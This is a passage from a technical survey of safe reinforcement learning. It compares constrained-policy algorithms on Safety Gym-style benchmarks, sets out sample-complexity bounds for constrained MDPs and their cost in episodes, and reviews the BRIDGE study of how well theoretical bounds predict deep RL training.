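No method met the limit reliably on PointGoal2, where even LBPO had unsafe policies 34% of the time. Sikchi and colleagues blamed the environment, because they could not find a safe policy there even when they trained on cost alone. Many theorems assume that some policy meets the limit, and this assumption probably holds in PointGoal2 even though their training did not find such a policy. The hazards and vases do not move on their own, so a robot that stays in a clear spot should incur no cost. In the 2019 results, TRPO-Lagrangian's violation was also very low on average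 over the six Point environments, which included PointGoal2.

### One algorithm, several programs

Safety Gym relied on software whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark with more robots and tasks and released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. To check the library, they compared some of its algorithms with other implementations, including Safety Starter Agents, the code that accompanied Safety Gym. The table shows their results, converted to cost per episode and averaged over four navigation tasks: CarButton1, CarGoal1, PointButton1 and PointGoal1. The limit was again 25.

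| Algorithm | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Original authors' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38 | 70 | 62 | – |
| FOCOPS | 31 | – | – | 86 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27 | 23 | 20 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 18 | – | – |

The four algorithms differ by at most 15 within SafePO, but CPO varies by 32 between programs and FOCOPS by 55, so the choice of program can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Reward also varies between programs. On PointButton1, CPO earned 12% of PPO's reward in SafePO, 70% in Safety Starter Agents and 3% in RL-Safety-Algorithms. On CarButton1, FOCOPS had a cost of about 30 per episode in SafePO and 150 in the original code, but the original code also earned over ten times as much reward. In cases like this, two programs for the same algorithm balance reward and safety differently.

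Whether FOCOPS appears safer than CPO depends on the implementation, so comparing one implementation of each cannot settle which is safer. The difference between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is more robust, since CPO had the higher average cost on these tasks in every library that contains both. Ji and colleagues had an interest in showing that SafePO performed well, but that gave them no obvious reason to favour a Lagrangian method over CPO.

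Building every algorithm on the same base also reduces this problem. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave eight algorithms the same TRPO core, network size and training procedure, so that any differences between them would come from the safety component.

Ji and colleagues also ran a wider comparison within SafePO, and the results varied by type of task. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in 14 of 20 navigation tasks, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met it in 8. In six velocity tasks, where a robot earns reward for running but incurs cost for going too fast, CPO met the limit every time, PPO-Lagrangian five times and TRPO-Lagrangian four. CPO's cost also stayed closer to the limit during training, while PPO-Lagrangian's spent more time far above and far below it. This fits the 2017 finding that Lagrangian methods overshoot.

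### Two new methods from 2026

Papers that propose a new algorithm usually include a table comparing it with older ones. *CSPO* (June 2026) introduces Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, a Lagrangian method with a faster response to violations. While cost is too high, CSPO replaces the usual penalty weight λ with

λ + α × excess / G²,

where the excess is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, G measures how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If cost changes steeply, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. If cost changes slowly, the algorithm pushes harder.

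The paper proves that this extra term leaves the solutions of the original constrained problem unchanged. It also proves that a small enough training step reduces the violation whenever the violation is above a certain threshold. Neither result limits the cost of the policies during training. On all nine tasks tested, with five runs each, CSPO's average cost was within the limit at the end of training, and it returned to safety faster than PPO-Lagrangian. On PointGoal, for example, it took 3.1 rounds of training instead of 7.1. The second result gives reason to expect faster recovery, although its proof assumes exact gradients and the program estimates them from samples.

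*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) introduces CCPO, an algorithm that learns a risk score between 0 and 1 for each state. In its simplest form, the score is γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps before the policy first does something unsafe. The score is higher the sooner a violation comes, and it is 0 if the policy never does anything unsafe.

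At each update, CCPO computes one policy change that would raise reward and another that would lower risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left. Hao and colleagues prove that this update both raises expected reward and lowers average risk. The proof assumes exact gradients and a step size below a threshold that depends on how quickly the gradients change, which is hard to know for a neural network. Under a further assumption, they prove that the policy gets close to the lowest achievable risk after a finite number of updates, though policies before that point may still be unsafe.

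CCPO was tested on four navigation tasks with five runs each. Near the end of training on CarGoal, it violated the constraint in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 47% for CPO and 48% for PPO-Lagrangian. Averaged over the four tasks, the rates were 2.5% for CCPO, 32% for CPO and 29% for PPO-Lagrangian. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty, had the second-lowest rate, about 10%, but earned less reward than CPO on every task.

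Hao and colleagues also simulated emergency braking, a much simpler problem in which only the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle matter. They tested each policy from 15 starting points. CCPO and CPO always stopped in time, although CPO's policy incurred a 39% higher penalty than the best possible policy, where the penalty includes hard braking and speed. PPO-Lagrangian failed from at least one starting point.

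### The order by proof and the order by violations

The next table lists methods by their proven guarantees on violations, strongest first. The classification follows the original papers and Zhao and colleagues, who list a bound on violations for CPO and for PCPO, a variant that first improves reward and then projects the policy back towards the limit. They list no guarantee for TRPO-Lagrangian or for IPO, which adds a penalty that rises steeply near the limit.

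The four results columns show the normalised violation in Safety Gym, the number of SafePO navigation tasks on which the method met the limit, the average cost on four navigation tasks in *CSPO*, and the average share of episodes with violations in the CCPO paper.

| Method | Result about violations | 2019: violation | 2023: tasks within limit, of 20 | June 2026: mean cost (limit 25) | November 2026: violating episodes |
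|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | Bound at every update, tighter than CPO's | – | – | 29.2 | – |
| CPO | Bound at every update | 0.593 | 8 | 28.2 | 32% |
| PCPO | Bound at every update | – | 9 | – | – |
| FOCOPS | Same formula as CPO, for an idealised policy | – | 7 | – | 35% |
| CCPO | Risk falls at each update if gradients are exact | – | – | – | 2.5% |
| CSPO | Large violations shrink if steps are small | – | – | 23.9 | – |
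| PPO-Lagrangian | No bound during training | 0.026 | 14 | 24.7 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | No bound during training | 0.018 | 8 | – | – |
| PID-Lagrangian | No bound during training | – | 9 | 26.6 | – |
| IPO | No bound during training | – | – | 29.5 | – |

On navigation tasks, ranking the algorithms by the strength of their guarantees does not give the same order as ranking them by violations. PPO-Lagrangian had fewer or smaller violations than CPO in all four comparisons, though the difference in the last column is small. C-TRPO has a tighter bound than CPO but had a slightly higher cost. Some methods without a bound also did badly, so the lack of a proof does not predict safety either.

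The ranking of algorithms by strength of guarantee matches their ranking by violations more closely on locomotion tasks, in which a robot must run without going too fast. In *CSPO*'s tests, C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two and IPO on four. In SafePO, CPO and PCPO met the limit on all six velocity tasks, but so did PID-Lagrangian. CPO also did better than PPO-Lagrangian in the emergency-braking test.

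A likely reason is that the guarantees' assumptions come closer to holding on locomotion tasks. CPO and C-TRPO rely on good estimates of how the next policy's cost will differ from the current one's. In navigation, a new random layout in every episode makes cost vary widely, and Ji and colleagues found larger swings in performance on navigation tasks than on velocity tasks. In locomotion, episodes under the same policy are more alike, so a batch of them gives a better estimate. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by varying the randomness while keeping the rest of the task the same.

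CSPO and CCPO have the best results in their columns, but each result comes from the paper that introduced the method. Researchers know their own algorithm well and may spend more time tuning it than its rivals. CSPO used an α of 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, while the older methods' listed settings were the same for all tasks. In the CSPO paper's experiment on PPO-Lagrangian's penalty settings, a high starting weight often made the algorithm too cautious, and a low one could lead to long violations or large swings. PPO-Lagrangian's place in any of these rankings therefore depends partly on who tuned it.

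The two 2026 papers also report different results for the older methods. CPO's average return on CarGoal was 26.7 in one and 12.7 in the other, while its return on PointGoal was almost the same in both. Comparisons between two older methods are probably more trustworthy than comparisons with a paper's new method, because the researchers have less at stake in them. The finding that CPO does no better than PPO-Lagrangian in navigation comes from such comparisons, and it has held up across several research groups and programs.

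### From simulated costs to real harm

An algorithm can meet Safety Gym's cost limit and still cause many unsafe events. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run exactly at the limit throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues noted that algorithms like those they tested, which learn only from fresh experience, must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. Nobody could train a robot around people this way. The benchmark is more relevant to a robot trained in simulation before deployment. In that case the final policy matters most, and a limit on its average cost still allows some very bad episodes.

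The costs are also crude. A hazard is a circle on the simulated ground, and a robot that drives through it suffers no damage. Brushing a vase for one step incurs the same cost as hitting a moving object. Ray and colleagues based these elements on practical problems in robotics but did not intend them as exact simulations. A method that keeps the number of such events low might still have rare high-speed collisions, which would barely raise the count.

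Three or five training runs are too few to reveal occasional failures. If one run in ten produced an unsafe policy, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no unsafe policy in five runs and a 73% chance in three. Many theorems guarantee success with a probability of 95% or 99%, but five runs per task are too few to verify that probability on any single task.

Benchmarks are much better for comparing methods on similar tasks than for estimating how often a particular robot would hurt someone. They can show that a type of algorithm tends to exceed its limit when layouts are random, or that a proof has not led to fewer violations. Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to complex real-world applications, and their tasks do not fully cover the constraints that matter when people work with machines.

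## Sample-complexity bounds for learning under constraints

CPO's theorem limits the cost of the next policy, but not how long an agent must train to find a good one. A sample-complexity bound gives a number of episodes, or of single steps, after which an algorithm has very probably found a good enough policy. With an accurate bound, an engineer could judge whether a robot can learn a task in a reasonable time, and how much extra training a stricter safety requirement would take.

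### What the theorems count

The theorems in this section apply to problems with a finite number of states and actions. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each state and H the number of steps in an episode. If a warehouse robot's state is just which of 1,000 floor squares it occupies, S is 1,000. Treating each camera image as a state would make S too large for these theorems to be useful, because even 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰ different images. Reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so neither can total more than H in an episode.

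Liu and colleagues define two goals for the policy π that an algorithm returns. Both require its expected reward to come within a tolerance ε of the best reward possible under the cost limit d. They differ in the cost they allow:

- relaxed feasibility: C(π) ≤ d + ε
- strict feasibility: C(π) ≤ d.

In either case the algorithm may fail with a small probability δ. The difficulty of the strict goal depends on the Slater constant,

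ζ = d − (lowest expected cost of any policy).

If the limit is 10 and the most cautious policy has an expected cost of 5, then ζ is 5. Because costs are never negative, ζ cannot exceed the limit, so a tight limit always means a small ζ.

### From a simulator to ordinary episodes

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied an easier version of the problem, in which the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state. It picks a state and an action, and the simulator returns a next state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that the learner needs this many samples:

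- relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
- strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the episode length. The formula for the relaxed goal is the same as the one for learning without constraints. The strict goal also has a lower bound of the same form, so its bound is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

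A real robot cannot start wherever it likes. To practise at the far end of the warehouse it has to drive there, and it may not yet know how. Liu and colleagues proved in February 2026 that ordinary episodes are nevertheless enough, and that the learner needs about

- relaxed: SAH³/ε² episodes
- strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

These formulas are also the best possible, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For the strict goal, Vaswani and colleagues had proved the lower bound for algorithms that use a simulator. A simulator can imitate ordinary episodes, so the same bound applies to algorithms that learn from episodes.

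Both papers assume that the learner already knows the reward and cost of each action in each state and only has to learn where its actions lead. Both say that unknown rewards and costs would change the results little.

### How the 2026 algorithm learns

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues estimates transition probabilities from the share of times each action in each state led to each possible next state, separately for every step of the episode. It updates these estimates only when the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has doubled, so an action taken a million times in the same state triggers about 20 updates. Rare updates help the proof because the policies depend on the estimates, and frequent changes would make the errors in the two hard to separate.

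Estimates based on a few visits are unreliable, so the algorithm calculates a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. It adds the bonus to the reward and subtracts it from the cost. An aisle that the robot has hardly entered therefore looks more rewarding and safer than it probably is, which encourages the robot to explore it. This optimism about cost makes violations likely early in training.

For the strict goal, the algorithm compensates by lowering the limit to d − Δ, where Δ = ζε/(2H). If d = 10, ζ = 5, H = 100 and ε = 1, the lower limit is 9.975. For the relaxed goal, it raises the limit by ε/2. The higher limit guarantees some room even when ζ is almost zero, so ζ does not appear in the relaxed formula.

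Before each episode, the algorithm plans within its estimated model with a version of the Lagrangian method. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current penalty weight by working backwards from the last step, then adjusts the weight by comparing that policy's estimated cost with the shifted limit. After the last round, the agent runs a mixture of the resulting policies for one real episode. In the strict theorem, the number of rounds before each episode is proportional to H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²), or 1.6 billion in the example. Sample complexity doesn't include this computation because planning uses no new data.

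The guarantee covers only the mixture the algorithm returns, which combines all the policies it ran, with equal weight on each episode.

### Why a small Slater constant makes learning harder

Vaswani and colleagues explain the role of ζ with a single choice between two actions. Restated in terms of cost, their example has a risky action with a reward of H and a cost of d + ζ, and a safe action with no reward and a cost of d − ζ. The best policy within the cost limit d chooses each action half of the time and earns H/2 on average.

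Suppose H is 100, ζ is 5 and the learner overestimates the cost of the safe action by 0.2. To meet the limit by its own estimates, it must choose the safe action about 51% of the time, so it earns about 1 less than it could. If it underestimates the cost by 0.2, it chooses the safe action only 49% of the time, and its true expected cost is about 0.1 above the limit. With ε = 1, only the relaxed goal allows this excess.

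With ζ = 0.5, an error of only 0.02 would lose the same amount of reward. Measuring an average ten times more accurately takes about a hundred times as much data, which is why the strict formula includes ζ².

The full proof applies the same idea to larger problems, using a family of SA + 1 problems. One is a reference problem, and each of the others differs from it slightly in what a single action does in a single state, which is enough to change which policies are acceptable. An algorithm that succeeds on the whole family must test every action in every state accurately enough to detect such a difference, which accounts for the factor SA.

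### The price of strict safety

If S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 100, ε = 1 and ζ = 5, and we again ignore constants and logarithms, the relaxed formula gives 10¹⁰ episodes and the strict formula gives 4 × 10¹². At one episode per second, these would take about 317 years and 127,000 years.

The strict goal needs 400 times as many episodes, a factor equal to (H/ζ)². To be sure of meeting the limit, the learner has to aim below it by some margin Δ. It could do this by following the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. Each episode under the safest policy loses at most H in reward, so the margin lowers average reward by up to HΔ/ζ, or 20Δ in this example. To keep that loss to at most 1, the margin can be no more than 0.05. The learner therefore has to estimate expected costs to within about 0.05 instead of 1, and this twentyfold increase in accuracy takes 400 times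 as much data.

An engineer could give up reward instead of collecting more data. If the algorithm is run on the relaxed goal with a limit of 9 and ε = 1, the returned policy has an expected cost of at most 10, and learning takes only 10¹⁰ episodes. However, its reward could be up to 21 below the best possible, in a task where no policy's reward can exceed 100.

| ζ | Strict episodes ÷ relaxed episodes | Strict episodes |
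|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 400 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁸ |

The last row matters for serious accidents, where an engineer might set a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per episode. Since ζ cannot exceed the limit, the strict formula gives at least 10¹⁸ episodes. The relaxed goal doesn't help unless ε is also much smaller. With ε = 1, it would allow 1.01 expected unsafe steps per episode, about a hundred times the limit.

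The figures would be much larger with constants and logarithms included. One part of the bonus used by Liu and colleagues is about 60 × H × log(1/δ′) divided by the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state at a given step, where δ′ is a very small number that depends on the size of the problem. For 10¹⁰ episodes and δ = 0.05, this part alone exceeds 100, the largest possible reward for an episode, until that count reaches about 4,400.

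The strict algorithm also requires the value of ζ, which an engineer is unlikely to know. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate it to within a factor of two with a simulator. If 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and ε is 1, this estimate takes about one ten-thousandth as many samples as the learning itself.

### A safe result after unsafe training

Strict feasibility applies to the policy the algorithm returns, so the agent may behave dangerously while learning it. Liu and colleagues sum signed violations, so a cautious episode offsets a dangerous one.

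In the example with a limit of 10, suppose 0.02% of the training policies have an expected cost of 100, the highest possible, and the rest have an expected cost of 9.975. The average is about 9.99, so the mixture meets the strict goal. But 0.02% of 4 × 10¹² episodes is 800 million, and the robot would do something unsafe at every step of each one. The dangerous policies also remain in the mixture, so an engineer who draws one policy from it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deploying a dangerous one.

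Safe training needs some prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that engineers supply a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is below the limit. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses an optimistic estimate of each policy's reward and a pessimistic estimate of its cost, which includes an added margin for uncertainty. At first it runs only the supplied policy. As data accumulate, the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls, and eventually other policies also have pessimistic estimates within the limit. The algorithm then runs whichever policy has the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit.

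During the first phase, the robot only repeats the policy it was supplied with. If that policy has a cost of 5 in the running example, the bound on the length of this phase is about 2 × 10¹⁷ episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Without a known safe policy, the best guarantee in the 2021 paper is that the total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts. The algorithm for this case starts with a large safety margin and reduces it over time. The constant bound improves on earlier ones, which grew with the square root of the number of episodes, but it need not be small. In the example it is roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ units of cost. The total is also signed, so episodes under the limit can offset violations, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in early episodes.

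*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends safe training to agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. Its algorithm, CSTRL, also needs a known safe policy and that policy's cost. When a new policy might exceed the cost limit, CSTRL chooses randomly between the two policies before the episode begins. For example, if the limit is 10, the safe policy's cost is 5 and the new policy's cost could be as high as 30, CSTRL chooses the safe policy with probability 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.

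Li and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violation, which is correct for expected cost. Yet in one episode out of five, the robot follows a policy whose cost could be three times the limit. In the first episode of the example, CSTRL has about a 5% chance of choosing every action at random. If it does, the 95% chance that it would have picked the safe policy would do little to protect people near the robot.

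The next table applies the formulas to the running example, with a safe policy that costs 5 and a single reward.

| Result | What engineers supply | Guarantee during training | Episodes for an average reward within 1 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, strict | ζ | None for individual policies | 4 × 10¹² |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | Every policy within the limit on average | 4 × 10²⁰ |
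| Li and colleagues, CSTRL | A safe policy and its cost | Every random choice of policy within the limit on average | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

These differences probably overstate how much longer safe training takes, so they don't show that it takes a hundred million times as long. The formulas for OptPess-LP and CSTRL contain S³ where the 2026 strict formula contains S, which suggests that the proofs behind the first two are looser.

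The requirement for a safe policy is easier to meet than these numbers suggest. Li and colleagues mention a rule-based driving controller that puts collision avoidance first and obeys strict speed limits. If engineers have such a policy but do not know its cost, a variant of CSTRL first estimates the cost by running the policy repeatedly. In the example, with 10¹⁰ planned episodes and δ = 0.05, this takes at most about 88,000 episodes. That bound includes the constants and the logarithm, and it is small because the algorithm estimates only one average.

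### Bounds for particular problems

The strict formula depends on the problem through ζ, but it still covers the hardest problem with a given S, A, H and ζ. An instance-dependent bound uses more detail about the particular problem. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) derive one in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, where the constraint applies to the average cost of each action. Their bound is on regret, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with running the best safe policy from the start.

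One part of the bound depends on how much the total reward varies under safe policies, so constraints can make this part smaller. For example, if every route with unpredictable rewards is unsafe, the agent has less to learn about reward once it has ruled those routes out.

The other part depends on the safety identification complexity, which measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions. An action whose average cost exceeds the threshold by Δ contributes 1/Δ², so an excess of 0.2 contributes 25. An action can also be unsafe because it sometimes leads to a dead end, a state with no safe action. If this happens with probability p, the action contributes the dead end's complexity divided by p, because the agent has to take the action about 1/p times to see the dead end once.

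Zuo, Stradi and colleagues also measured violations, which few papers of this kind do. Vaswani and colleagues report no experiments, and the main texts of the 2021 and February 2026 papers contain only theorems and proofs. In the test of identification complexity, an agent chose between a safe action with a reward of 0.4 and an unsafe action that had a reward of 0.5 but sometimes led to a dead end. The table shows averages over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each.

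| Chance of the dead end | Excess cost there | Identification complexity | Times the agent took the unsafe action | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 125 | 117 | 9.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 932 | 9.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 111 | 127 | 7.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1,057 | 21.41 |

The theory predicted the number of unsafe choices very well. When complexity rose eightfold or ninefold, unsafe choices rose roughly eightfold. It predicted total violation poorly. Total violation did not change when only the chance of the dead end changed, because the agent had to see the dead end about 46 times before ruling it out, however long that took, and only those visits added to the violation. A separate bound on violations has a term proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the excess cost. When Δ fell from 0.3 to 0.1, this term tripled and the measured violation rose by a factor of 2.7.

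To get these results, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues reduced the margin of error on costs to 17% of its theoretical size and the exploration bonus to 0.3%. With the full margin, the agent would have needed about 2,000 visits to the dead end before ruling it out. Each unsafe choice had a 5% chance of leading there, so the agent would have made about 40,000 of them, four times the number of episodes in the run. The theory therefore predicted how difficulty changes from one problem to another, but its recommended settings would have made the algorithm far too slow.

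The violation bound was vacuous in a larger test, in which an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares in episodes of 20 steps. Without constants or logarithms, the general formula gives a total violation of about 1 million over 10,000 episodes, but the highest total possible under the threshold is 80,000. The measured total was 1,426, compared with 2,816 for an algorithm that ignored safety.

### Predictions about ζ that experiments could test

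The experiments by Zuo, Stradi and colleagues varied cost gaps and dead ends, not ζ. A similar test of ζ would be easy to run on a small map where the tester can calculate the safest and the best policies exactly. The tester would keep the map fixed and lower the cost limit towards the cost of the safest policy. The formulas of Liu and colleagues suggest that each halving of ζ should quadruple the episodes needed for the strict goal but leave the number for the relaxed goal roughly unchanged, at about the number needed to learn with no constraint.

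If difficulty rose more slowly than this, ζ would be less useful for predicting how long training takes. The theorem would still be true, because it describes the hardest problems and the map might be an easy one. Very small values of ζ may also be rare in practice, since even small random changes to the limit would usually leave more room. Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise.

Safety Gym casts doubt on whether the Slater constant ζ can rank realistic tasks. With a cost limit of 25, ζ is about 25 in both PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, because a robot can avoid all cost by standing still. Yet PointGoal2 has far more obstacles, and no method that Sikchi and colleagues tested reliably met its limit. ζ depends only on the safest policy, which here does nothing, so it does not measure how hard it is to reach the goal safely. A bound that ranks such tasks correctly would have to measure that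 difficulty as well, which is why the BRIDGE study's comparison of several bounds with deep reinforcement learning is useful.

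## The BRIDGE study: comparing bounds with deep reinforcement learning

Theorems about learning under a cost limit rarely come with measurements, but a large study has compared bounds with measurements for reinforcement learning without a cost limit. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated five sample-complexity bounds for each of 155 environments and compared them with the number of steps that two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to learn the best policy. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

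### Writing out every state of a game

Calculating an instance-dependent bound requires a full description of the problem, which for a video game means a table of the next state and the reward for every action in every state. For many popular test environments, nobody even knew how many states there were. Laidlaw and colleagues built these tables for 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 gridworlds from MiniGrid, and named the collection BRIDGE. All of these environments are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the program that built the tables had to try each action only once in each state.

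The program began with a queue that held only the starting state. It took a state from the queue, set the game to that state, tried an action it had not yet tried there, and recorded the reward and the next state. It added new states to the queue and stopped when no untried actions remained. It then merged states that had the same screen, rewards and next states. The largest tables hold tens of millions of states. Building and analysing a table took from under a minute to about five days and used up to 500 gigabytes of memory.

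To keep the tables manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues shortened the games to between 10 and 200 steps and left out any with more than 100 million states. In most of the Atari games, one step lasts half a second, so a 50-step version covers the first 25 seconds of play.

The table also gives the highest total reward that any policy can earn, and a training run succeeded only if it reached exactly that total. PPO therefore failed in the 100-step version of the Atari game Freeway, where it scored 12 out of a possible 13 points. Laidlaw and colleagues paused training regularly to test the current policy and recorded the number of steps at the first perfect score. They also accepted a run if more than half of its training episodes in one round were perfect. They took the median of five runs and kept the better of two settings for each algorithm. Within 5 million steps, PPO succeeded in 95 environments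 and DQN in 117.

### Five bounds and their results

S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, and T is the number of steps in an episode. The bounds are:

- **Worst-case:** the agent may have to try half of all possible action sequences.
- **Exploration bonus:** an algorithm called R-MAX assumes that every untried action earns the maximum reward, so it keeps trying new ones until it has found the best policy or tried every action in every state.
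- **Covering length:** L is the number of random episodes that gives an even chance of having tried every action in every state.
- **Planning window:** W is how many steps ahead the agent must look to choose correctly if it ignores all later rewards.
- **Effective horizon:** H also measures how far ahead the agent must look, but it uses random play to estimate the later rewards.

The table shows how well each bound matched PPO's results. The last row uses DQN's measured steps as the prediction.

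| Predictor | Formula | Rank correlation | Median ratio | Success or failure predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | T·Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Exploration bonus | S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Covering length | T·L | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window | T²·Aᵂ | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Effective horizon | T²·Aᴴ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's measured steps | – | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

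The rank correlations and ratios cover only the environments that PPO solved. A ratio of 31 means that in half of these environments, the bound was at most 31 times larger or smaller than the measured value. For the last column, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated PPO's successes from its failures. Always predicting success would have been right in 61% of cases, so the worst-case bound was almost no help.

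The effective horizon ranked the environments about as well as DQN's training runs did. Of the five bounds, it ranked them best for DQN, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the planning window.

Twenty-nine of the 33 gridworlds have six actions and 100 steps, and the worst-case bound for each is 3.3 × 10⁷⁹ steps. PPO solved one of these 29 in about 36,000 steps and failed in seven others.

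These theorems are about algorithms other than PPO and DQN, so PPO can exceed a bound without contradicting the theorem. The effective-horizon bound, for instance, applies to a simpler algorithm called GORP, although Laidlaw and colleagues also prove related results for two variants closer to PPO and DQN. In a 10-step version of the game Atlantis, this bound is 800 steps, but PPO needed 11,000.

### Why a bound can be close in size and still rank badly

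Of the five bounds, the exploration-bonus bound had the best median ratio (20) but a rank correlation of only 0.26. A good ratio is fairly easy to get here because most of PPO's results lie between 10,000 and 1 million steps. A guess of 100,000 steps for every environment would have been within a factor of four more than half the time, even though it doesn't distinguish harder environments from easier ones.

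The next table compares two environments that the exploration-bonus bound ranks in the wrong order. One is an easy 20-step level of Jumper, a Procgen game, and the other is SimpleCrossingS11N5, a MiniGrid gridworld.

| | Jumper, easy level | SimpleCrossingS11N5 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 120,000 | 85 |
| Exploration-bonus bound | 21.5 million | 51,000 |
| Effective-horizon bound | 3,600 | 2.5 billion |
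| Steps PPO needed | 224 | 542,000 |

Jumper has far more states than the gridworld, so its exploration-bonus bound is about 400 times higher. But random play reaches Jumper's goal in about half of all episodes, and PPO can learn the level without seeing most of the states. In the tiny gridworld, random play almost never reaches the goal. The effective-horizon bound is about 4,600 times too high for the gridworld, a much larger error than the exploration-bonus bound's, but it ranks the two environments correctly.

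In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) had already found that measures from theory tend to capture only part of what makes a problem hard. They distinguish the difficulty of reaching all the states from the difficulty of working out the best action once the data have been collected. In small gridworlds, they compared three measures with the regret of a well-tuned algorithm. One measure was the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states hardest to travel between.

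When Conserva and Rauber made the environment replace more of the agent's actions with random ones, the diameter grew faster than regret. Random movement makes it harder to reach a particular state, but it also makes the agent's choices matter less, an effect the diameter doesn't reflect. A second measure, based on how much the value of the next state varies, fell while regret rose.

### GORP and the effective horizon

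Laidlaw and colleagues based the effective horizon on a pattern they noticed in BRIDGE. The random-play value of an action is the average reward an agent collects if it takes that action and then acts at random until the episode ends. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the highest random-play value is optimal. PPO solved 80 of these environments but only 15 of the other 51.

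This is plausible because an agent that moves at random is more likely to reach a goal if it starts nearby. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) gives a proof along these lines for a corridor of five squares with a single goal.

GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

1. From the current state, it tries every sequence of k actions.
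2. It finishes each sequence with random play, repeats this m times and averages the total reward.
3. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

GORP makes T choices. For each one it tries Aᵏ sequences m times, in episodes of T steps, so it uses T²·Aᵏ·m steps in total. This equals T²·Aᴴ if

H = k + log m / log A.

The effective horizon is the smallest value of H over all choices of k, where m is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy for that k. The 10-step version of Atlantis has four actions, and k = 1 and m = 2 are enough. GORP therefore needs 10 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 800 steps, and the effective horizon is 1.5.

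The number of repetitions depends on how clearly random play separates good actions from bad ones. If rewards are never negative and k = 1 is enough, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that GORP needs at most about

m = 6 ln(2TA) × QV/Δ².

Here Q is the random-play value of an action, V is the most reward the agent can still earn, and Δ is the gap between the best random-play value and the next best. The formula uses the state and action on an optimal path that make QV/Δ² largest.

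In a combination lock problem, only one sequence of T actions gives a reward of 1. After the correct first action, random play completes the sequence with probability 1/Aᵀ⁻¹. Q and Δ both equal this probability, so m has to be about Aᵀ⁻¹ and H is about T, which is no better than the worst case. If each correct action instead gives a reward of 1 immediately, H is small however long the episode lasts.

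H is just as small if all those rewards come at the end of the game, because random play continues to the end and collects them. W rises from 1 to T, because rewards beyond the planning window aren't counted. This difference helps explain why the bound based on W was typically too high by a much larger factor than the bound based on H. H was smaller than W in 82% of the environments.

### The first 25 seconds of Freeway

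In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The 50-step version offers three actions at each step, so there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible action sequences. Trying half of them takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ steps.

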